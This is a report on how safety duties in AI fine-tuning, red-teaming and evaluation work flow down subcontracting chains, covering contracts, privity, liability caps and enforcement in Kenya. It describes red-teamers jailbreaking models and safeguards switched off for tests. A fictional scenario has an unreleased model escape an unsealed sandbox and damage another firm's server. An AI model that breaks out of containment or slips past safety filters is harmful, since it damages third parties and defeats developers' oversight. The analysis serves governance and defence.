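# How safety obligations pass to subcontractors in AI fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluation work

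## Who does the outsourced work, and what they are asked to keep safe

Companies that train large AI models and set the rules for their use, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, buy much of the human labour behind those models from outside firms. In this report, "developers" are the companies that train the models, and "vendors" are the firms they pay for this work. Some vendors supply data for fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings. Others do red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults, or evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Many vendors give part of the job to a subcontractor, a company or freelancer that has no contract with the developer.

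Developers attach safety rules to this work. Whether those rules bind the person at the end of the subcontracting chain depends on what each contract passes on and on the law of each country involved.

### The work, and what the vendor holds

In a typical fine-tuning task, a worker reads a request and two draft answers, then follows written guidelines to pick the better one or write a third. The magazine Inc. obtained one set of guidelines from Surge AI, a US data-labelling company. Under these guidelines, according to Futurism, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay accusing gay people of pushing an agenda, but may tell a joke about gay people that insults nobody. It should not answer a question about how to break into an office building, but may explain in general terms how intruders look for unsecured entrances. Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research;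 it was last updated in July 2024.

Vendors doing this work hold prompts and guidelines, which show how a model is meant to behave and what its limits are. They may also hold personal data. Contracted workers in Nairobi reviewed and labelled footage that users of Meta's AI glasses had recorded, according to a newspaper investigation described in TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

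Rating answers often requires a live model as well, and that model can have weaker safeguards (the filters and monitors added to a released model) than the public version. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Access without these filters extended beyond a few specialist testers to roughly 50,000 people. Outside vendors had vetted them, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

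A red-teamer plays the attacker, for example by trying to talk a model into giving dangerous biological advice. Anthropic searched the conversations from those eleven months for harmful biological content. After it set aside the high-risk transcripts of its own teams, 440 were left, of which 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises. Surge sells this service too. According to Contrary Research, its annotators try to break an AI agent's safety and security guidelines and then advise on repairs. A red-teaming vendor has access to the model, sometimes before release, and builds up a record of the attacks that worked, which is itself sensitive.

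Evaluation can be as simple as checking whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. A more demanding evaluation measures how well a model can hack into a fictional company. The model runs on isolated computers, called a test environment or sandbox. Developers switch off safeguards for such tests to measure raw capability, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), which reports on Irregular, a testing firm with offices in Israel and the United States. The vendor then holds a capable model without its usual safeguards and also runs the sandbox that keeps it off the internet.

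In practice, these jobs overlap. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, in which the research centre Stanford CRFM scores the company's disclosures, quotes Anthropic as saying that workers on outside platforms do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The only contract covering someone who spends the day attacking a model may therefore be one written for data labelling.

### From the developer to the freelancer

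A developer typically contracts with a vendor headquartered in the United States or Europe. The vendor works through a local subsidiary, which employs people directly, hires them through a staffing firm or engages freelancers online. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's study for the research organisation SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. Twenty have their headquarters in the United States, though the work may be done elsewhere. Some intermediaries are outsourcing firms, such as TELUS Digital and Sama, which typically employ or contract workers to serve a client. Others are crowdwork platforms, such as Clickworker and Scale AI, where a large pool of people takes on individual tasks.

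TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) explains that Mercor, which Silva also counts as a platform, connects developers with contractors and subject experts for training and evaluation. Platforms can also be linked. Microsoft's crowdsourcing system UHRS connects directly to vendors such as Appen and Clickworker, and *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes people who reach tasks through all three as independent "work providers". Some outsourced staff work in the developer's home country. The US union CWA has collected accounts from people who rate Google products at Telus and evaluate AI writing at GlobalLogic.

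| Developer | Vendor and next link | Who does the work, and where | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Surge AI, through its subsidiary DataAnnotation.Tech | Remote contractors, countries not disclosed | Futurism |
| Meta (contract ended in 2026) | Sama, through its Nairobi delivery centre | Employees in Kenya | TechCabal |
| Meta | Covalen | Workers in Dublin | Silva |
| Google | GlobalLogic | Workers in the United States | Silva |
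| Microsoft | UHRS, linked to Appen and Clickworker | Freelancers in many countries | Silva |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta (paused in April 2026) | Mercor | Contractors and subject experts | TechRepublic |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Irregular | Testing firm with offices in Israel and the United States | Semafor |

Africa is the best-documented offshore region. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identifies 17 firms in data labelling and content moderation, the screening of material that users post. Ten of the firms have active operations in Africa, across 43 countries. The researchers, who worked with a union of African content moderators, also surveyed 81 workers, nearly all of them moderators and most of them in Kenya. Of the 63 who answered a question about contract length, 15 had contracts of under three months and seven had no contract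 at all. The survey is small, and the researchers do not claim that it is representative. Even so, the result matters for safety rules that are passed down by contract, because seven workers had no contract in which to include them.

Where freelancers do have a written contract, they can take on new work under it with little formality. Under Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, a published contract for freelancers who label data, a freelancer who accepts a project on the platform creates a binding statement of work. Its terms include the project details and requirements the platform displays at that moment. If a developer's rule is missing from both the standing agreement and the displayed terms, the freelancer has not agreed to it.

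Ahmad (2026) writes in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* that workers often do not know which global firm they are working for or how long the subcontracting chain above them is. Developers can also be unaware of what happens further down the chain. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, Surge workers fine-tuning Anthropic's Claude used a spreadsheet of websites to trust or avoid, which was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider flagged it. In a statement reproduced in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used*, Anthropic said it had been unaware of the document and had no part in writing it. If that is right, the instructions those workers followed came from Surge alone.

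### The safety obligations

Five obligations recur in developers' published rules and in their accounts of what went wrong.

- Contain the model. Whoever runs a test environment has to make sure that the model cannot get out of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* speaks of verifying that a sandbox is sealed where intended, and of monitoring that can intervene in real time.
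- Keep access and data secure. This covers login credentials, prompts, personal data and the model itself. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* extend to all systems, personnel and processes that touch confidential data, and OpenAI also expects suppliers to assess their risks at least once a year.
- Exclude forbidden content. Training data should not teach a model to give answers that the developer prohibits, and people with access to a loosely guarded model should not use it to get such answers for themselves.
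- Report incidents. In the Supplier Code of Conduct that OpenAI updated in October 2026, a supplier has 48 hours from becoming aware of an actual or suspected security incident to notify the company in writing.
- Protect workers from harmful material. Labelling violent text, or provoking a model into producing it, can injure the person who does it. The usual safeguards are advance warning, limits on exposure, psychological support and a right to refuse a task. *Locating Risk* (2025) observes that the standard frameworks for documenting datasets do not directly address this danger.

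Some of these duties have to pass through more contracts than others. Containment falls on whoever operates the test computers, often the vendor itself, so it may need to pass through only one contract. Data security and worker protection have to reach every individual who opens a task. The developer has its own reasons to enforce most of these duties, which mainly protect itself and the public. Worker protection, such as limiting a freelancer's exposure to violent material, instead benefits someone who took no part in negotiating the contract.

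### The instruments, and the rule of privity

A usage policy is the developer's published set of rules on what its models may be used for. It is written mainly for customers, but it also binds a vendor that has accepted it, either by opening an account or by signing a contract that refers to it. Red-teamers need some exception, since their job is to provoke output that the policy forbids.

A supplier code is a company's published set of rules of conduct for the firms it buys from. OpenAI says its code applies to subcontractors and "sub-tier suppliers" as well as direct suppliers, but that alone does not create a contract with a firm that never agreed to the code. Terms on a web page gain contractual force when a signed document refers to them. For example, Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, publishes an *Inbound Master Services Agreement* on its website. A vendor that signs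 a short statement of work mentioning the agreement accepts whichever version is posted on the day the statement takes effect.

Under the rule of privity, only the parties to a contract can generally enforce it or be bound by it. Suppose a developer hires a vendor, the vendor hires a staffing firm, and the staffing firm hires a freelancer who copies confidential prompts. The developer can sue the vendor if the vendor promised to keep the prompts secret or to take responsibility for its subcontractors. It generally cannot sue the freelancer for breach of contract, because the freelancer promised the developer nothing. Likewise, if the vendor promised the developer that nobody would label violent material for more than a few hours a day, the freelancer generally cannot enforce that promise.

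There are ways around the rule. The law may let someone outside a contract enforce it as a third-party beneficiary, although commercial contracts often exclude this. A developer can have each worker sign a confidentiality agreement directly with the developer. Some duties, such as those in data protection or trade secret law, do not depend on a contract.

The usual remedy is a flow-down clause, which obliges each contractor to put the same duty into its own subcontracts, so that the duty eventually reaches the freelancer. But if the staffing firm in the example leaves the clause out, the freelancer is not bound by it. Even if every contract includes the clause, each party can normally bring a claim only against the party it contracted with directly, so a developer that wants redress has to go through the vendor.

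An audit right lets one party inspect another's premises, systems or records to check whether the clause was copied and obeyed. A developer has this right over a subcontractor only if it is written into the subcontract. Audits are also more practical in some chains than in others. In the African survey, 37 of the 67 people who answered a question about their place of work were always on site, where an inspector could at least visit. A crowdwork platform has no comparable workplace, so an inspector could examine only accounts and logs.

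### What the public can see

Most contracts between developers and vendors are confidential. Silva reports that in 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused even to disclose which annotation services they used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. Their average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, though the comparison is rough because 55 of the indicators were new and some of the older ones had become stricter. Anthropic scored zero for disclosing its main sources of human-generated data, the instructions it gives them, and the pay, location and protection of the workers. The company acknowledged using "a variety of third party data generation vendors" and called further details proprietary.

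Published templates and codes are the strongest remaining evidence, because anyone can read their exact words. They show the terms a company offers its vendors, but a large vendor may have negotiated different ones, and outsiders can't check. Developers' own incident reports contain facts that outsiders could not have found, but the developer chooses what to include. Leaks and press investigations provide evidence from further down the subcontracting chain, but usually rely on a single document or a few witnesses. Workers could fill many of the gaps, but in the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 of 63 respondents listed strict confidentiality agreements among their problems, and 52 feared reprisal for speaking up. That study also has weaknesses. For example, it lists one outsourcing firm, Africashore, as having more than three million employees, which is hard to believe.

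Official questions do not always get full answers. In a follow-up letter about Anthropic's security incidents in 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, listed points that the company had not fully answered, including which models, time period and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs had covered. Any statement about what a particular vendor agreed to therefore has to be identified as a published term, a reported term or an inference from how the parties behaved afterwards.

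## One safety obligation followed through four contracts

Suppose a developer in California wants outsiders to test its unreleased models. It sets three conditions. The models may run only on computers without internet access, someone must check that isolation before each run, and anyone who discovers a breach must report it. The developer hires a vendor in the United States. The vendor's Kenyan subsidiary operates the test computers in Nairobi, and a local staffing firm supplies the testers. One of them, a freelancer, starts the runs at the subsidiary's office.

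A test stalls because a software package is missing. The freelancer connects the machine to the office network to download the package, forgets to disconnect afterwards, and starts the next run without the check. The model gets into another company's server and damages it. Repairs, compensation and a delayed release cost the developer $5 million.

This case is fictional, and so is the sample wording below.

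| Contract | Sample wording | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and vendor | "Vendor shall run Pre-Release Models only on computers with no internet connection, shall test and record that isolation before each run, and shall report any failure to Developer within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Vendor shall place the same duties on its subcontractors." | Binds the vendor in full |
| Vendor and subsidiary | "The Client Agreement forms part of this Agreement. Subsidiary assumes Vendor's obligations as they relate to Subsidiary's work." | Probably passes on the duty, but perhaps not the remedies |
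| Subsidiary and staffing firm | "Supplier shall maintain security standards equivalent to those that bind Company." | Leaves the firm to guess the standard |
| Staffing firm and freelancer | "Contractor shall follow the security instructions displayed for each project." | Depends on what the screen shows |

The ban on internet access is missing from the last contract. If the project page required only that testers use the office computers and keep their passwords secret, the freelancer did not break any promise.

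### Copying the duty or referring to it

The companies could have copied the three conditions into every contract so that the last person in the chain could read them. But each contract would have to define "Developer" for a duty to "report to Developer" to make sense, and every copy would need an amendment when the developer changed its rules.

Incorporation by reference saves that labour, because one sentence brings in the whole upper contract. Under the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Remedial Construction Services, LP v. AECOM, Inc* (2021), the reference must be clear and unequivocal, the drafter must call it to the other party's attention and get that party's consent, and the incorporated terms must be known or easily available. The last condition is awkward in AI work, because if the developer's contract with the vendor is confidential, the staffing firm may never see the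 terms it has agreed to. An annex containing only the safety terms would avoid this problem. Mondaq's *Flow Down Clauses and Incorporation by Reference in Construction Contracts* adds that some courts require a document to exist before another can incorporate it, so incorporation could fail if a vendor signs up its testers before it signs with the developer.

The AECOM case also shows which terms tend not to carry over to a subcontract. AECOM had a contract with Shell to dismantle and clean up a disused terminal in California, and hired a subcontractor, RECON. The subcontract incorporated the 151-page main contract, and RECON took on AECOM's obligations "as they relate to Subcontractor's performance of the Work". When RECON sued, AECOM relied on an arbitration clause in the main contract. The court refused to apply the clause because RECON had accepted duties about the work, which did not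 include Shell and AECOM's agreement on how to settle their own disputes. The subcontract also had its own clause on litigation in court, and its terms took precedence over the main contract in case of conflict.

Holland & Hart's *Flow Down Clauses* describes a case in which a Utah court took a similar view of termination terms. On this reasoning, the ban on internet access would probably apply to the Kenyan subsidiary, because the ban concerns how the subsidiary does its work, but the developer's rights to inspect, terminate and arbitrate might not.

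Routine clauses in a subcontract can also defeat a reference. Many subcontracts state that they are the entire agreement between the parties. Holland & Knight's *Simple Incorporation By Reference Is Insufficient* (2011) describes an aircraft-painting dispute in which the subcontract contained such a clause and an appeal court held the incorporation of an earlier agreement ineffective. Courts have also let a specific subcontract term prevail over conflicting general flow-down language, according to Kegler Brown's *General Incorporation or “Flow-Down” Language Cannot Trump Specific Language of the Subcontract*.

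A drafter also has to choose between "same" and "equivalent" terms. "Same" can pass on less than it seems to, though it sounds safer. The law firm Reed Smith (2016) reports a Virginia case in which a university claimed more than $7 million from a builder for defective work, twelve years after the building was finished. Virginia sets no time limit on such claims by state bodies. The builder settled for $3 million and tried to recover it from a subcontractor bound by "the same terms and conditions". The Supreme Court of Virginia held that these words did not waive the subcontractor's own five-year time limit, because a waiver needs clear knowledge and clear intent, so the builder could not recover the $3 million.

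The word "equivalent" lets each company fit the duty to its job. The staffing firm doesn't own the computers and cannot promise to isolate them, but it can promise that its testers will run the check. But each company then decides for itself what counts as equivalent, so "no internet connection" may become "a secure environment" in one contract and "an approved office" in the next. It seems best to copy word for word the few rules that must not vary, and to allow "no less protective" terms for the rest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Appellate Decision Highlights Importance of Ensuring Consistency* (2021) similarly advises contractors to consider putting an arbitration clause in the subcontract itself. For the freelancer, the copied rule could be very plain: "Run the isolation check before every test and save the result. If it fails, or if anyone has connected the machine to a network,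 do not start the model. Phone this number."

### Consent, inspection and termination

The developer cannot insist on good wording in a contract it does not know about, so it needs some control over subcontracting. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), which advises companies that buy AI tools, recommends a right to approve subprocessors (firms that handle the customer's data for the vendor), flow-down obligations, and notice of changes. A developer that buys testing can ask for the same terms. It can approve each subcontractor by name, which is slow, or give general permission and keep a right to object within a set time.

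Either method can fail to cover the staffing firm. Suppose the vendor may use its own affiliates freely, and the contract defines a subcontractor as a firm the vendor itself hires. The subsidiary then needs no approval, and neither does a firm the subsidiary hires. Even if the vendor breaks a consent clause, the developer gets only a claim against the vendor. The staffing contract remains valid, and the freelancer still has access to the model.

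In the example, the vendor promised a result, so it is in breach no matter who connected the machine. If it had promised only to "instruct its personnel" on isolation, it could answer that it had done so. National Law Review therefore recommends that vendors accept responsibility for whatever their subprocessors do or fail to do. With that term, the developer can claim against the vendor for the freelancer's mistake even though the flow-down failed.

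An audit right in the developer's contract covers only the vendor. At the vendor's American office, an inspector would find a written policy and perhaps a monthly summary of isolation checks. The original logs are in Nairobi, and the staffing firm has the instructions that the freelancer saw. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* describes the same gap for companies that buy AI tools, whose audit rights frequently do not extend to the firm that supplies the underlying model. It suggests, as a fallback, that the vendor promise good-faith efforts to enforce audit rights against its subcontractors, or hand over the reports and attestations those subcontractors make available. But the sample staffing contract contains no audit rights to enforce. It would be cheaper to have the test computers log each isolation check, and the subsidiary send the log to the developer after every run, than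 to write audit rights into every contract. This requires no visit, although someone still has to read the logs.

Termination has the same weakness. If the developer ends its contract with the vendor, the three lower contracts continue until someone ends them, and the freelancer's login may still work. Each lower contract needs a right to suspend work at the developer's request and a duty to delete the model and the data. The developer can switch off access if it hosts the model itself, but it depends on the subsidiary to act if the model's files are on computers in Nairobi.

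### Who can enforce the duty

Suppose now that all four contracts state the obligation correctly, but the vendor has gone bankrupt. The developer wants to sue the staffing firm directly but has no contract with it.

Since 1872, California's Civil Code has let a person outside a contract enforce it if it was "made expressly for the benefit" of that person. The state's Supreme Court set out the current test in *Goonewardene v. ADP, LLC* (2019). The outsider must in fact benefit from the contract. Providing that benefit must have been a motivating purpose of the contracting parties, and it is not enough that they knew it might follow. A lawsuit by the outsider must also fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. A developer named in the isolation clause would have a fair case under this test.

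A freelancer would find it harder to enforce a promise in the developer's contract about working conditions. The opinion cites an earlier case in which farmworkers could not recover unpaid wages from the merchants who bought their employer's produce. The freelancer's chances would improve if the contract stated that the clause exists for the workers' benefit and that they may enforce it.

The staffing contract, however, is between two Kenyan companies, so Kenyan law probably governs it, and that law is less settled on whether an outsider can enforce a contract. In *Aineah Liluyani Njirah v Agha Khan Health Services* (2013), the Kenya Court of Appeal thought that a United Nations employee might have a claim under an insurance policy that the UN had bought for its staff. It also wrote that an outsider should be able to enforce a term when the contract expressly gives that right. But in *Savings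 & Loan (K) Limited v Kanyenje Karangaita Gakombe & another* (2015), the same court restated the older rule that an outsider cannot sue even if the contract "purports to give him the right to sue". It contrasted this with the United Kingdom and Singapore, which have changed the rule by statute.

The 2015 judgment also describes a way around privity. A member of a motoring association had sued a lender over a home-loan scheme that the lender had agreed with the association. The court let his case go to trial because he might have had a separate, collateral contract with the lender. A developer can create such a contract deliberately by having the staffing firm sign a one-page undertaking: "In return for Developer's approval of Supplier as a subcontractor, Supplier promises Developer that its testers will run the isolation check before every test." Because the developer is a party to this contract,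 privity does not prevent it from enforcing the promise.

### Nine days to hear of a breach

Reporting deadlines add up when each company reports only to the one above it. Suppose each company has 72 hours to report after it becomes aware of a problem, and the freelancer tells the staffing firm about the network connection on a Monday. If every company uses its full 72 hours, the staffing firm tells the subsidiary on Thursday, the subsidiary tells the vendor on Sunday, and the vendor tells the developer on Wednesday of the following week. That takes nine days, even though every company has met its deadline. If the freelancer is also allowed 72 hours, the total can reach twelve days, and if the freelancer never notices the mistake, none of these reporting periods begins.

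Shortening the deadline in only the top contract does little. With OpenAI's 48-hour term between vendor and developer, news would still take eight days to travel up the chain. The developer can instead include a term that treats the vendor as aware of whatever its subcontractors know. The vendor would then be in breach after three days, which gives it a reason to set shorter deadlines in its subcontracts, but the term alone would not make the news arrive sooner.

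If the staffing firm must notify the developer and the subsidiary at the same time, the maximum delay falls to 72 hours. For this to work, the lower contracts have to name the developer, or at least give a contact address, and their confidentiality clauses need an exception for safety reports.

### Who pays for the $5 million loss

Liability caps are typically based on the fees paid or payable under the contract, according to National Law Review. This example assumes each cap equals one year's fees, which are $2 million for the vendor and $200,000 for the staffing firm. A claim between the vendor and its subsidiary would only move money within their group, so the table treats them as one party. The freelancer has no savings worth pursuing.

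| Party | Loss or liability | Recovers | Left to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $5,000,000 | $2,000,000 from the vendor | $3,000,000 |
| Vendor and subsidiary | $2,000,000 | $200,000 from the staffing firm | $1,800,000 |
| Staffing firm | $200,000 | Nothing from the freelancer | $200,000 |

The staffing firm, whose tester made the mistake, bears 4 percent of the loss, and the developer bears 60 percent.

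The developer could recover even less, because contracts often exclude lost profits. If $4 million of the loss came from sales missed because of the delayed release, the developer could claim only $1 million under such a clause, well below the cap.

The developer could also negotiate a "supercap", which multiplies the ordinary cap for certain kinds of harm. A supercap of three times the annual fees would be $6 million, and the developer would recover its whole $5 million loss. The vendor could still collect only $200,000 from the staffing firm, so it would bear the remaining $4.8 million.

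An indemnity, by contrast, covers losses from a stated cause, usually claims by third parties. National Law Review recommends keeping indemnities outside the cap. If the contract does this, and $1.5 million of the loss is compensation to the company whose server the model damaged, the developer recovers that sum in full, plus $2 million of the remaining $3.5 million, and bears $1.5 million itself. An indemnity that covers too much can be unenforceable, though. The builder's indemnity in the Virginia case was void under state law because it extended to the builder's own negligence.

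Some misconduct removes the cap. In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (Liu, 2025), the California Supreme Court considered a manufacturer accused of planning to copy its client's barbecue sauce and sell it directly to the client's main customer. The client sought $6 million in lost profits and punitive damages, which the contract excluded. The court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury to another's person or property, however sophisticated the parties are. It added that limits remain valid for a breach of contract, even an intentional one, unless the conduct also violates an independent legal duty.

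Steptoe's *California Supreme Court Holds Contractual Limitation of Liability Provisions Cannot Limit Damages* explains that the ruling did not change earlier law on negligence. Parties may limit liability for ordinary negligence in some cases, depending on a six-factor test, but generally cannot release each other from liability for gross negligence.

If California law governs the vendor's contract, the liability cap probably still applies when the freelancer simply forgot. It would probably not protect a vendor that stole the model to sell it. The troubling case is a manager who knowingly skips the isolation checks to save time. That is an intentional breach of contract, and the vendor owes at most $2 million for it unless a court finds gross negligence or a separate legal wrong.

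### Enforcing a claim in Kenya

The developer and the vendor can settle their dispute in an American court, and the subsidiary and the staffing firm can settle theirs in a Kenyan one. Cross-border claims are harder to resolve, for instance if the developer sues the staffing firm on the firm's direct undertaking to the developer.

Suppose the undertaking specifies California law and California courts, and the developer wins there. Kenya's *Foreign Judgments (Reciprocal Enforcement) Act* lets the winner of a foreign case register the judgment and enforce it like a Kenyan one, but only if it comes from a designated country. The *Foreign Judgments (Reciprocal Enforcement) (Extension of Act) Order* (Kenya Gazette, 1984), as later amended, lists Australia, Malawi, Seychelles, Tanzania, Uganda, Zambia, the United Kingdom and Rwanda, but not the United States. The developer would therefore have to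 file a new suit in Kenya and use the American judgment as evidence of the debt, as Abdullahi, Osman and colleagues explain in *Litigation 2026*.

English courts would be a better choice in principle. The developer could register an English judgment within six years, and it could ask the Kenyan High Court to order the staffing firm's other clients to pay the developer what they owe the firm. Registration does not cover punitive damages, and it is not automatic. In 2024 the High Court refused to enforce a British judgment for the software company Opera against a Kenyan firm, according to Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr's *Foreign governing laws and enforcement of foreign judgments in Kenya* (2024). The parties had signed a simple contract that referred to standard terms on Opera's website, and the court found the governing law unclear. Developers that bind suppliers to terms on a website should therefore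 name the governing law in the document that the supplier signs.

Arbitration avoids much of this. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which both Kenya and the United States have joined, courts must enforce an arbitral award made in another member country unless one of a few defences applies, such as an invalid arbitration agreement, lack of proper notice or conflict with public policy. The losing side cannot reargue the merits. An award made in San Francisco is therefore easier to enforce in Nairobi than a judgment from a San Francisco court.

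Arbitration can still take time. Kenyan law strictly limits appeals in disputes over awards, but in July 2025 the Court of Appeal let one go ahead because it concerned a judge's refusal to step aside, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. The AECOM ruling also shows that each contract needs its own arbitration clause. A joinder clause, like the one AECOM had for disputes with Shell, would let one tribunal hear the vendor and the staffing firm together.

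Money is a poor remedy if the freelancer has kept a copy of the model. The developer then wants an injunction ordering the freelancer to stop using the copy and delete it. The Kenyan statute covers orders to pay money or hand over movable property, so it does not help with a foreign injunction. Foreign inspection orders face a similar obstacle. A Scottish court had ordered experts to inspect tea estates in Kenya, and Africa Legal's *Foreign Decisions Cannot Be Imposed on Kenya* reports that Kenya's Supreme Court barred them from entering to carry out the inspection without authorisation. According to the court's own summary, *Elly Okong'o Ingang'a & 6 Others versus James Finlay (Kenya) Limited* (2023), it also referred the judgment to parliament and the Attorney General so they could develop legislation on judicial assistance.

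A foreign developer that needs to act quickly should apply directly to a court in Nairobi, and its contract should allow this even if all other disputes go to arbitration. Spencer West's *Kenya Court of Appeal Clarifies Enforcement Rights of Foreign Lenders* reports a ruling that a foreign company can enforce its contracts in Kenya without registering there.

None of this produces money from a staffing firm with few assets, so the developer has to arrange protection beforehand. It can require the firm to carry insurance that covers professional errors and cyber incidents and names the developer as an additional insured, require a guarantee from a richer company, or hold back part of the fee until the work is over. Insurance has limits too, and California bars insurers from covering wilful wrongs.

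### Whether lost business works better than lawsuits

The developer can stop paying the vendor much sooner than it could win a lawsuit. It might not sue over most of these breaches anyway, because a claim capped at $200,000 and spread over two countries could easily cost more than it brings in. At $2 million a year, the vendor earns about $167,000 a month. If the developer pays 60 days in arrears, it always holds about $333,000 of the vendor's money, and the vendor also stands to lose next year's $2 million. Meta paused its work with Mercor in 2026 without a court judgment. *Contract clauses*, the Open Contracting Partnership's guide for public bodies that buy AI, says that a good contract is short, clear and a tool for building trust, and that even the most stringent one is no failsafe.

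This is probably right for a vendor that wants to keep a large client. Losing the account would hurt more than paying damages up to the cap, and it could happen within days. But the threat works only if the developer finds out about the breach, and a vendor that expects to lose $2 million a year for admitting one has a strong reason to say nothing. A developer that relies on this pressure would benefit from promising milder treatment for breaches that are reported promptly. National Law Review lists suitable measures, such as service credits, repeating the work and closer monitoring.

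The developer also needs a contractual right to withhold payment, because withholding it without that right may be a breach of contract. Its leverage weakens quickly below the vendor. The staffing firm doesn't bill the developer and may have a dozen other clients. To put financial pressure on the staffing firm, the subsidiary would have to hold back part of the firm's fee until the isolation logs arrive, and the contract between them would need a clause allowing this.

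## What developers' usage policies and supplier codes require of vendors

A vendor can be a developer's customer, its supplier or both. A testing firm that opens an ordinary account to try out a released model is a customer and accepts the same terms as everyone else. If the developer pays the same firm to attack an unreleased model, the firm is a supplier and works under a private contract. Developers publish their customer terms in full but publish only some general rules for suppliers.

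### Terms for ordinary users

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's products or services. Anthropic lists app users, businesses that build on its models, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and the end users of other companies' products. Contractors who rate or attack models are not on the list, though "anyone who submits inputs" seems wide enough to include them. But a freelancer who works through a vendor's platform may never have agreed to the policy, either by opening an Anthropic account or by signing anything that mentions it.

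The text also changes. On 21 October 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, captured a version dated 12 November 2026. A vendor on a one-year contract may finish under different rules from those it started with, unless the contract fixes the version.

A vendor could easily break some of the ordinary rules. Anthropic forbids users to give others access in unsupported regions or to pass on access by unauthorised means, so a vendor may be in breach just by sharing its login with an offshore staffing firm. Training another model on Claude's outputs also needs Anthropic's permission. If workers at a data vendor use Claude to draft training examples for OpenAI without disclosing it, they break that rule. The vendor probably also breaks its promises to OpenAI, which requires suppliers to disclose the AI tools they use to generate its work and get approval for them.

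The policy also makes users responsible for what their AI agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. This is the closest Anthropic's public rules for users come to requiring testers to contain a model under test.

The standard terms give the tester little protection. For pre-release services, Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is less, and has no obligation to provide an indemnity. The limit is therefore zero for a tester with free access. A firm with bargaining power would presumably insist on better terms in a private contract.

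### Codes for suppliers

OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* is unusually specific about this work, with a part on "human data services", which include data labelling, model evaluation, red-teaming and the review of prompts and answers. Its protections against distressing material are mostly standard, but suppliers must warn workers about the material during recruitment, and workers who decline a task keep any pay the law entitles them to. OpenAI also bars suppliers from using subcontracting or platform arrangements to avoid their obligations under the code.

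OpenAI puts most of its detailed security rules in a separate document, the Supplier Security Measures, which it incorporates into each supplier's agreement. Ai2, a US non-profit research institute that trains its own models, uses much softer wording on subcontractors in its code for business partners.

| Published text | Whom it addresses | What it requires for subcontractors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's usage policy | Anyone who submits inputs | No duty to bind them, only limits on passing on access |
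| OpenAI's supplier code | Suppliers, staffing agencies and their subcontractors and sub-tier suppliers | "Relevant" next-tier suppliers must acknowledge and implement the code or equivalent standards |
| OpenAI's Supplier Security Measures | The supplier that signs the agreement | Written contracts with safeguards at least as stringent |
| Ai2's business code | Business partners | Ai2 "expects" them to comply |

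OpenAI's security document contains a "no less protective" flow-down clause. The supplier code is less certain to apply to the last company in the chain. In the fictional Nairobi tests, the vendor must get its Kenyan subsidiary to acknowledge the code if OpenAI would count the subsidiary as "relevant", a word the code does not define. If the subsidiary adopts the code itself, it takes on the same duty towards the staffing firm below it. If it instead adopts "equivalent standards" that cover only its own conduct, it may have no such duty.

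OpenAI can ask suppliers to name their subcontractors, and it can review a supplier's books, records and facilities during the contract and for one year afterwards. The security terms do not expressly extend that review to the subcontractors' premises. The terms also require suppliers to maintain physical security wherever anyone may store or open OpenAI's data, with visitors logged and escorted and video surveillance running day and night. A freelancer labelling data in a shared flat cannot meet these requirements.

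In its published security terms for professional services, OpenAI calls the firm it contracts with the "Subcontractor" and explains that this means the same as "Supplier". The word "Subcontractor" in those terms is therefore not proof that OpenAI's rules bind the firms its supplier hires.

The remedies for a breach depend on the underlying contract. OpenAI says its code supplements a supplier's contractual obligations, and that the company may act on serious or persistent breaches "consistent with applicable agreements". Workers at a subcontractor would have a hard time enforcing the code's promises about breaks and counselling, since American courts have refused to let factory workers sue on a retailer's code of conduct.

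### Permission to break the rules

Red-teamers have to do things that usage policies forbid ordinary users to do. In its voluntary commitments, Anthropic describes using outside red-teamers to test for misuse that its usage policy covers, such as fraud and inciting violence. Some of this testing may involve jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's restrictions by instructing it to produce harmful output. The policy bans jailbreaking only "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so red-teamers can do it with Anthropic's permission.

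The ban on designing biological weapons has no such exception, and Anthropic applies it to all users and all uses. Suppose a tester proves that a filter fails by getting Claude to produce instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Permission to jailbreak covers the method, but the public text doesn't make clear whether it also covers the subject matter. The tester needs a written exemption that mentions both the jailbreaking and the biological weapons content.

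Anthropic allows security research on systems that the tester owns or whose owner has agreed. This covers a fictional company simulated on the vendor's own computers, but not a real company's server that the model reaches by mistake, because its owner has not agreed. Approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences can also get adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's programmes.

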